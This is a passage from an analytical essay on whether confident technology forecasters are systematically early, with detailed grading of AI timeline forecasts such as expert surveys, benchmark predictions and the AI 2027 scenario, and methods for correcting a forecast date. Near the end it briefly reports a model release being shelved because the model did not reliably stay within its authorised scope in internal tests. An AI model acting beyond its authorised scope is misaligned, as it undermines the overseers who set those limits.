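The calculation must include unfulfilled forecasts, especially if confident forecasters have more of them. Suppose confident and hesitant forecasters each made 20 forecasts, and the median error of the fulfilled ones is +2 years in both groups. The hesitant group has one unfulfilled forecast, and the confident group has 11, each at least 15 years overdue. Dropping the unfulfilled forecasts would make the groups look the same. But if all 11 events eventually happen, the confident group's median error will be at least +15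 years.

When the actual wait for a technology is unknown, survival regression uses the probability that the wait would exceed the time observed so far. An added term can allow for technologies that will never arrive. The grader should report the result under several assumptions about what share of technologies will never arrive.

The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose the logarithmic errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 20% higher for forecasters who are one standard deviation more confident. At the usual 5% significance level, a grader would need about 150 independent events for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if many of the events have not happened yet.

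### Who could run it

Nobody appears to have tested whether the most confident forecasters are early. A study may exist in the large literature on technology foresight, but the major reviews of long-range forecasts don't include such a test. Tichy compared how optimistic experts were, but without the outcomes needed to tell whether their optimism was mistaken.

The Bryce data include dates and outcomes for hundreds of forecasts, but no measure of confidence. New Space Economy lists the nine attributes that the team recorded in its earlier work, including the technology's maturity and complexity, the forecast's country of origin and the type of publication. Researchers could return to the original documents and rate how confident the wording is. But the results would be limited because the team excluded many hedged forecasts, which are the most important ones for studying confidence.

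Recent forecasting tournaments record probabilities carefully, but their questions cover only a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had been settled by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) were about equally accurate overall. A reanalysis could check whether more confident participants also expected change too soon.

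The 2025 AI survey that Epoch AI reviewed had 421 forecasters, most of whom expected human-level machine intelligence very soon. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. As a group, then, they weren't too early on everything. Testing whether the most confident forecasters did worse than the rest would require the individual answers, because the combined forecast doesn't separate them.

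Old Delphi surveys are the most promising source of evidence because they asked many specialists about many technologies at once, and enough time has passed to grade their forecasts. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) compared forecasts from a study of the medical device industry with what happened, although they note that such comparisons are usually very difficult. Japan has the longest series of surveys. According to Doos, the series began in 1971 and ran every five years, with forecasts up to 30 years ahead, so the periods covered by the first five surveys had all ended by 2021.

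The German survey of 1993 may be the best place to start, because its experts rated their own knowledge and 33 years have passed. A grader could establish when each development happened, then compare the timing errors of the experts who rated themselves highest with those of their colleagues on the same questions. This would show whether Tichy's optimists were too early or the others were too late. Self-rated knowledge is only a substitute for confidence, so a clear result would be a reason to rerun the test on forecasts with stated probabilities.

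## How forecasts about AI have fared on timing

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and the best-remembered dates have passed without it. That alone shows little about bias, because until such a machine exists, only the forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as a chess title or a test score, are better evidence because many of those achievements have happened. Some of those forecasts were too early and others too late.

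### The pioneers

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many such forecasts and read them in context to see how widespread the early optimism was.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Signed timing error |
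|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | +30 years |
| I.J. Good: machines will set off an explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | At least +48 years |
| Good: someone will build an "ultraintelligent machine" | 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years | At least +32 years |

Good is unusual because he also gave a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or some time between 1972 and 1989. He was much less sure that anyone would build one at all, which he thought only "odds on" in the next hundred years. He also kept postponing his date, by a total of 16 years over the eight years from 1962 to 1970.

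Muehlhauser concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it by quoting forecasts badly. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

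The most extreme quotation about AI timing is probably worthless as evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that the robot Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could roam the Moon for months. A grader who accepts the quotation will record an error of at least 48 years for a forecast that Minsky may never have made. He did write in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which had not happened when he died in 2016.

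The pioneers' colleagues were more cautious. The earliest expert survey Muehlhauser found is a 1972 poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Of the 63 computer scientists who answered, 37 expected adult-level AI within 50 years, including 17 who expected it within 20. Those deadlines passed in 2022 and 1992, so these 37 (59%) were too early or wrong altogether. The other 26 may yet prove too late. The answers leaned clearly towards early dates, but much less than the famous quotations suggest.

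After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules for one narrow task. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that expectations were too high. People who later searched for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The common belief that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI therefore rests largely on one period of about 17 years that ended around 1973.

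### The 95 predictions

The best-known statistical study of these forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), started from a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some indication of when it would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group. If someone had dated only a lesser form of AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

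Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. The researchers concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that recent forecasts probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. They also noted that experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years.

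If people in every decade say "about twenty years", most of them will be too early. But two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the cluster, and the data have other problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the finding but cautions that the dataset is limited. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a version of the collection came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts had ties to the futurists' circle, and collectors with different contacts might have found a different pattern.

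AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison with failed predictions also has a flaw. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones have failed. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the rest, even though people made the same predictions each time. If the failed predictions in a real dataset look just like the whole set, the old and new predictions must have come from different distributions, which undermines the inference from the old to the new.

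AI Impacts compared old and new predictions. Those made before 2000 were very similar to those made after, but all six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for the whole dataset. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, that would have happened less than 2% of the time.

Repeatedly predicting that a breakthrough is 20 years away isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. If a breakthrough has the same 3.4% chance of happening every year, the median wait is 20 years, and it stays 20 years until the breakthrough happens. Someone who believed this could say "20 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 without contradiction. The cluster of forecasts around 20 years is therefore some evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from the progress around them, but poor evidence of how early they were.

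### The survey milestones

Forecasts of particular tasks avoid most of these problems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received replies from 352 machine-learning researchers. For each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that AI could do it. A 2022 follow-up asked a mostly different group the same questions. The table compares some of the median dates with the years in which AI first reached the milestones, as judged by Asterisk in 2023.

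| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
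| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Asterisk counted six of the 2016 forecasts as too early and six as too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". But a recount from the dates in the article gives six too late and seven or eight too early, depending on whether an error of half a year counts. A later table in the same article lists the milestones in two of the six "too late" forecasts, transcribing speech and turning video into a 3D model, as not yet reached by AI.

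Forecasts for 15 of the 32 milestones gave the same year, 2026, including all six that proved too late. That year was ten years away, which is a natural answer for something that sounds hard but possible, and Asterisk suggests that many researchers may have chosen dates in roughly that way. AI reached the six milestones in about half that time.

The grading needs updating because nine of the 15 milestones forecast for 2026 were still unmet in 2023, including composing a Top 40 song, assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres. If AI reached all nine in 2024 or 2025, 15 forecasts on the full list would be too late and seven or eight too early. If it has reached none of them by the end of 2026, six will be too late and 16 or 17 too early. Nobody seems to have published a full regrading, but the milestones are so varied that the result probably lies between the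 two.

One of the long-range forecasts has already proved much too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, well above the best human contestant. The model did not sit the contest under the same conditions as the students, but on any reasonable reading the date given in the 2016 survey was about 26 years too late. None of the forecasts on the list could yet have been shown to be 26 years too early, because the survey was only ten years old.

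In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, Levermore (2023) tested whether the experts' forecasts were generally too early or too late. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every development to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided their expected waits by 1.5. A parabola through the three scores is lowest for waits about 5% longer than the experts gave, so their forecasts had almost no overall bias.

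The same score makes the experts look less skilled than Asterisk suggests. Giving every milestone a 50% chance scores 0.25. If 11 of the 32 milestones had happened, as in Asterisk's first table, someone who gave each one a 34% chance would have scored 0.23. The experts knew roughly how many milestones would happen but little about which ones. Levermore warns that his verdicts were somewhat subjective, and that accuracy on these near-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones.

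The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Asterisk judged that by 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones sooner than the new group of experts expected, and none on time or later. Eight of the nine came before the year by which the experts had given them a 10% chance of happening. Some had happened before the survey was sent out. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the experts' median date for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT then met five more within about three months, though the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

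The count is lopsided partly because only a year had passed since the survey, so hardly any forecasts could yet have proved too early. That doesn't explain why respondents gave future dates for things that already existed. Asterisk's explanation is that many respondents give the same number of years whenever they are asked. If all of them did, the median date would have moved by six years between the two surveys, and if none did, it wouldn't have moved. It moved by three. For a task that AI would master in 2022, a habitual answer of "six years" was right in 2016 but six years too late in 2022.

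### How the question moves the date

The 2016 survey also asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2061. Others asked when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2138.

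The respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2061 but every job only by 2138, 77 years later. The second date should be no later than the first, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Just before giving the later date, the respondents had worked through a list of specific occupations, which may have reminded them of jobs that seemed hard to automate. If both conditions are met in 2050, the same experts will have been 11 years too late on one wording and 88 years too late on the other.

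Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying unfamiliar images, researchers said about 2020, but when asked for the probability by 2026, they said 50%. A grader should therefore compare surveys only on identically worded questions. On the high-level machine intelligence question, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a median of 2047 for a survey in 2023. Seven years earlier the median had been 2061, so the date moved 14 years closer and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24. If the expected wait had stayed the same, the date would have moved seven years later.

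Other forecasters have revised in the same direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the computing power of the human brain to estimate that transformative AI would arrive around 2052. Two years later she revised her estimate to 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for an easier version of general AI began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3, rose again, and fell steeply in 2022.

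If a forecaster's later view is better informed, the change in their forecast gives a provisional estimate of the first forecast's timing error, though another revision could eliminate that error. Cotra's first date was 12 years too late by her own later judgement, but part of her revision came from using a less demanding definition of transformative AI. According to Asterisk, Metaculus users overreacted to GPT-3 and then reversed themselves for no clear reason.

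### Benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked quickly, and some recent ones by experts have been far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of several hundred AI experts and forecasters. For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the panel's median forecast for 2026 was a best score of 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though on an earlier set of problems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough that a somewhat easier set is unlikely to explain all of it.

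To convert a gap in percentage points into a timing error, the grader needs to know in which year the panel expected a score of 33%. If the panel expected it in 2028 and it came in 2026, the forecast was two years late. If the panel expected scores to rise sharply and reach 33% in 2027, the forecast was one year late, although the gap in points would be the same.

The forecasters in the 2025 AI survey who underestimated the Cybench score overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. They expected 88% by the end of that year, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the best actual score at 81%. The forecasters also underestimated what the leading AI companies would earn, guessing only about half the actual amount. Whether AI forecasters appear too early or too late therefore depends on which question is chosen.

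In a 2025 exercise, Carlini found that the ranges his readers gave for AI in 2027 and 2030 were too narrow, which suggests a further reason for the misses. Some of these failures can be discovered years before the deadline, because a record score never falls. If someone gives a range of 40% to 60% for the best score in 2027 and a model reaches 70% in 2025, the range has already failed. But a range of 80% to 95% can't be shown to be too high until the end of 2027, however slow progress is. The first results will therefore make the readers look too cautious about AI progress, so it is safer to treat Carlini's finding as evidence that they were overconfident than as evidence that they expected progress too late.

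### Grading AI 2027 before the event

The most closely followed recent forecast of rapid AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company around the start of 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. None of this could be checked in 2025, but the scenario also included many predictions about the months before 2027.

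Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, used these to estimate how fast events were moving compared with their scenario. For each quantity they calculated a pace, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Overall they put the pace in 2025 at roughly 65%, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

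A pace can be turned into a timing error if it stays the same. An event that the scenario places n months after its publication will take n/m months at pace m, so the signed timing error is

n(1/m − 1).

Full automation of programming is about 21 months into the scenario and superintelligence about 33.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Error for automated programming | Error for superintelligence |
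|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average across categories of prediction | +15 months | +24 months |
| 65% | Headline figure for 2025 | +11 months | +18 months |
| 75% | Update of July 2026 | +7 months | +11 months |
| 84% | Median of the individual predictions | +4 months | +6 months |

The choice of average matters as much as the data. The lowest and highest figures come from the same February 2026 grading, yet one implies that superintelligence will arrive two years late and the other six months late. The graders preferred to average over categories so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate.

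The forecast was also unclear in places. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI models can complete. On that measure, progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, estimated that the world was only about one month behind the scenario after about six months.

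The largest doubt is whether the pace will stay constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly after 2025, and adjusting for this moved their estimate for the final run-up to superintelligence from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. However, the scenario's main idea is that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. If that happens, progress could start slowly and finish fast, and a forecast based on the early pace would be too late.

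### November 2026

Anthropic's AI development seems to have sped up in the autumn of 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that it was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

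In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that speedup five months later, so it was too late on this quantity, although it had been too early on most of its other numbers. Their newer model, last updated in August, did worse. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

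Other close observers were surprised as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The evidence is weaker than these reactions suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gains. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the years that METR used for comparison, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The assessment also covers only one company. Scripps News' *Anthropic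 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

The forecasters nevertheless changed their dates again. The table follows Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
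| April 2025 | AI begins to accelerate its own development explosively | Most likely year 2027, median 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI can do all of a leading company's programming | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably some time in 2027 |

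The postponement came with a new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described as putting full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the forecasters were "backpedaling". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the reversal in April mainly to METR's measurements, which had been rising faster than the forecasters had assumed, and to a new Anthropic model that had impressed them.

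Someone who graded the scenario in January 2026 would have found its timing far too early, but its authors thought in November that it was about right. A grader should be slow to use any one of these revisions to judge whether the others were correct.

### Was it a forecast of 2027?

Statements by its authors count against grading the AI 2027 scenario as a confident prediction. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wrote it because there was a lack of scenarios that played events all the way through. When it came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move so fast. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.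 Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The article suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning a roughly one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

This explanation has merit because when a distribution of dates has a long tail of late arrivals, the most likely year comes well before the median. Hanna, the hypothetical fusion forecaster, has a median of 2060, but under the lognormal distribution that fits her range, her most likely year is about 2044, and the chance that fusion arrives by then is only 21%. If she published a scenario called "Fusion 2044" and a grader treated the title as her median, she would look early about four times out of five even if her probabilities were correct.

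The caveat that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 only partly excuses the title AI 2027, since he and his co-authors chose it and readers remember a title better than a caveat. But the median is the right date to grade. At 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace, programming would be automated between August and December 2027. By their own unfavourable grading, then, his forecast was not early, provided that the explosive acceleration he predicted follows within a year or so.

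### Confident forecasts on both sides

Some forecasters are just as confident that transformative AI is far away. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published a paper called *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, such as inventing the right algorithms, making computing cheap enough, building good robots and avoiding a major war. They estimated the probability of each one given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities to get about 0.4%.

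The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but small errors in the same direction can change the result greatly. A product of 0.4% corresponds to an average probability of about 58% per step. If the average should have been 75%, the product would be about 6%. If it should have been 85%, the product would be about 20%, or fifty times the original figure, even though no single step would have to look badly wrong.

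Lifland and colleagues made a very different forecast in November 2026. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task and be able to automate all white-collar work. Nobody could sensibly hold both this view and the paper's, although the two aren't direct opposites. The paper requires machines that can also do physical work at low cost, so an AI that replaced office workers in 2027 would not refute it unless robots followed by 2043.

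The November forecast can be scored in about a year. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, someone who said 65% will get a logarithmic penalty of about 1.0 and someone who said 35% a penalty of about 0.4, both of which are modest. The forecast of less than 1% can fail at any time before 2043, for a penalty of at least 4.6, but it can't succeed until then. In the meantime, people would notice if it failed but not if it was on track to succeed, while the opposite is true for someone who expects AI soon.

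Researchers can grade parts of such forecasts earlier by comparing the price of computing, the abilities of robots and the share of research that AI does on its own with what each side expected for a given year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Researchers could also compare these two groups on questions that resolve sooner, as with the institute's 2022 tournament.

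## Correcting a forecast of transformative AI for timing error

Suppose in 2026 a forecaster, Marta, gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. A listener who thinks confident forecasters tend to be early could correct her date in at least three ways. He could move it toward a larger group's date (shrinkage), lengthen her expected wait by a percentage, or add a fixed number of years.

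In the table, the reference date for shrinkage is 2050, the median that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave in 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The weight is the share of the answer that comes from Marta's own date. The 30% stretch is only an illustration. The two decades come from the gap that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

| Correction | Calculation | Corrected median |
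|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage, weight 0.25 | 0.25 × 2030 + 0.75 × 2050 | 2045 |
| Shrinkage, weight 0.5 | 0.5 × 2030 + 0.5 × 2050 | 2040 |
| Shrinkage, weight 0.75 | 0.75 × 2030 + 0.25 × 2050 | 2035 |
| Stretching the wait by 30% | 2026 + 1.3 × 4 | About 2031 |
| Adding two decades | 2030 + 20 | 2050 |

### Why the corrections disagree

Stretching Marta's wait barely moves her date because she expects to wait only four years. The listener would have to multiply her wait by 3.5 to reach 2040 and by six to reach 2050. Shrinkage moves her date much further because her date is 20 years from the reference date. Adding two decades moves her date by the same amount regardless of her wait or the reference date.

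The pattern changes for forecasts with longer horizons. The next table shows how many years each correction adds to three forecasts made in 2026.

| Correction | Forecast of 2030 | Forecast of 2046 | Forecast of 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage, weight 0.5 | +10 | +2 | −8 |
| Stretching the wait by 30% | +1.2 | +6 | +12 |
| Adding two decades | +20 | +20 | +20 |

These figures are also the average signed timing errors that a grader would find at each horizon if the correction were right, so past forecasts can help to choose between the corrections. Shrinkage fits best if the nearest dates prove too early and the most distant ones too late. Stretching fits best if errors grow in proportion to the wait, and a fixed addition fits best if they are the same size at every horizon.

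A grader needs forecasts with several different horizons to see such a pattern. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months took between six and 18. If the delay grows in proportion to the horizon, the multiplier is between one and three, and Marta's date becomes 2030 to 2038. If the delay is fixed at up to a year, her date becomes 2030 or 2031. Forecasts for six months ahead can't show which is right.

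The case for adding two decades is the weakest. That figure is at most an upper limit, and AI Impacts expects part of the gap to come from the excessive pessimism of people who stayed out of AGI research. The forecasts used to measure the gap also mostly looked decades ahead, so they don't justify adding 20 years to a short-range forecast, such as a company's promise to release a product next month.

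The best available figure for stretching a forecast probably comes from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose forecasts would have scored best if the predicted waits had been about 5% longer. The same change would make Marta's date about ten weeks later. But most of those researchers were not especially confident, so the right multiplier for her may be larger.

Some theory supports shrinkage, but it doesn't determine the weight, which depends on how noisy people's guesses are. Transformative AI is a single event, so nobody can estimate the weight from AI forecasts alone. The listener has to estimate it from forecasts of other technologies or use his judgement.

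If errors are proportional to the wait, averaging the logarithms of the two waits, 4 and 24 years, makes more sense than averaging the dates. With equal weights, this gives a wait of √(4 × 24), or 9.8 years, and a corrected date of about 2036 instead of 2040.

### Whether old errors apply to new forecasts

Marta could object that other people's mistakes are weak evidence about her forecast, because many of the earlier forecasters were guessing, whereas she extrapolates measured trends. AI Impacts partly agrees, since it expects the selection bias only in forecasts that rest on personal judgement, not in explicit procedures that others can check for bias.

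*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives one such procedure, based on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made them twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that AI would be able to replace them when the speed-up reached a factor of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast at the start, the answer would be about a year later, so a large error in this input has a fairly modest effect on the forecast.

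Two other methods, based on the length of the tasks AI can complete and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Despite the agreement between methods, by November Lifland had moved his median for an AI that can replace human researchers from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

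Marta's use of measured trends is a good reason to give her date more weight, perhaps 0.75 instead of 0.25. It doesn't justify a weight of 1, because no trend-based forecast of transformative AI has yet come true.

The reference date of 2050 may also be wrong. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that pessimists consider only one way of building a technology, find a step that looks too hard, and conclude that the technology is far off. But only one approach has to work. If five independent approaches each had a 20% chance of succeeding by 2035, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67%. Approaches to AI are not independent, since nearly all of them need the same chips, so the actual chance would be lower. Still, if the panel's members reasoned the way Gwern describes, 2050 is too late, and shrinking toward it would make Marta's forecast worse.

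### Recent errors in the other direction

Many recent forecasts underestimated AI. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. He underestimated it too. In August 2025 he expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI has apparently solved one already, although nobody has formally validated the proof.

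These errors are a good reason not to lengthen every forecast automatically, but poor evidence for shortening Marta's. AI reached that FrontierMath level in roughly a fifth of the time Todd had expected. Dividing Marta's wait by five would bring transformative AI within ten months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

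Transformative AI also has to change the economy, and forecasters have not been too cautious about its economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

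If the length of real tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening. His evidence is limited because Google's data cover only one period and the 16 minutes include his own allowance for impossible or ambiguous tasks. It is still closer to what Marta is forecasting than a mathematics test is, so the listener would do better to take his multiplier from forecasts about real work where he can.

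### Corrections the forecaster has already made

A careful forecaster may have already adjusted her date before publishing it. The model the AI Futures Project used in preparing AI 2027 gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave 2030 instead, because he expected the model to have unnoticed faults. Measured from the scenario's publication in April 2025, his forecast made the wait at least 30% longer than the model's did. Adding another 30% for the same reason would count the same doubt twice.

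Marta can't have adjusted her forecast much toward the panel's date, though. If her 2030 were already an equal average of 2050 and her own first guess, that guess would have been 2010, 16 years before she made the forecast. For her first guess to be in the future, she must have given 2050 a weight of less than one sixth. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times allows a larger adjustment, but with equal weights her first guess would have been only eight months after the date she made the forecast.

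A forecaster may have already adjusted her estimate toward some other date, such as 2035. Anyone who wants to correct for timing error should ask for her unadjusted date and apply the correction to that.

### When AI could be built and when it will be

A forecast can affect whether it comes true. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy spurred Szilard to prove him wrong, and a warning that AI is close could persuade companies or governments to slow down, or make them race. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and urged the industry to pause. If companies took that advice and the AI arrived in 2033, a grader who ignored that condition would record the forecast as six years early.

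In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Rob Wiblin, Ord says one of the most common mistakes he sees is forecasting when AI "could" arrive instead of when it "will". Events in 2026 showed that the two dates can differ. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Someone who had forecast that the public could use such a model by October was too early, even though the model existed by then.

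Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasters were not clear about which question they were answering, and some of them explicitly assumed that nothing would hold AI back. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. A listener who wants to know what will actually happen has to account for the chance of a slowdown himself. If Marta's forecast of 50% by 2030 assumes no slowdown, and he thinks a serious slowdown is 50% likely and would cut the chance to 20%, his overall probability is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%, or 35%.

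This distinction also gives forecasters an excuse, since they could blame a missed date on a slowdown. A two-week pause is about 1% of Marta's four-year wait, so it can't explain a miss of several years. She should write down in advance what would count as a slowdown. If governments then halted the largest training runs for 18 months, it would be fair to grade her as if she had said mid-2031.

### Matching the definitions

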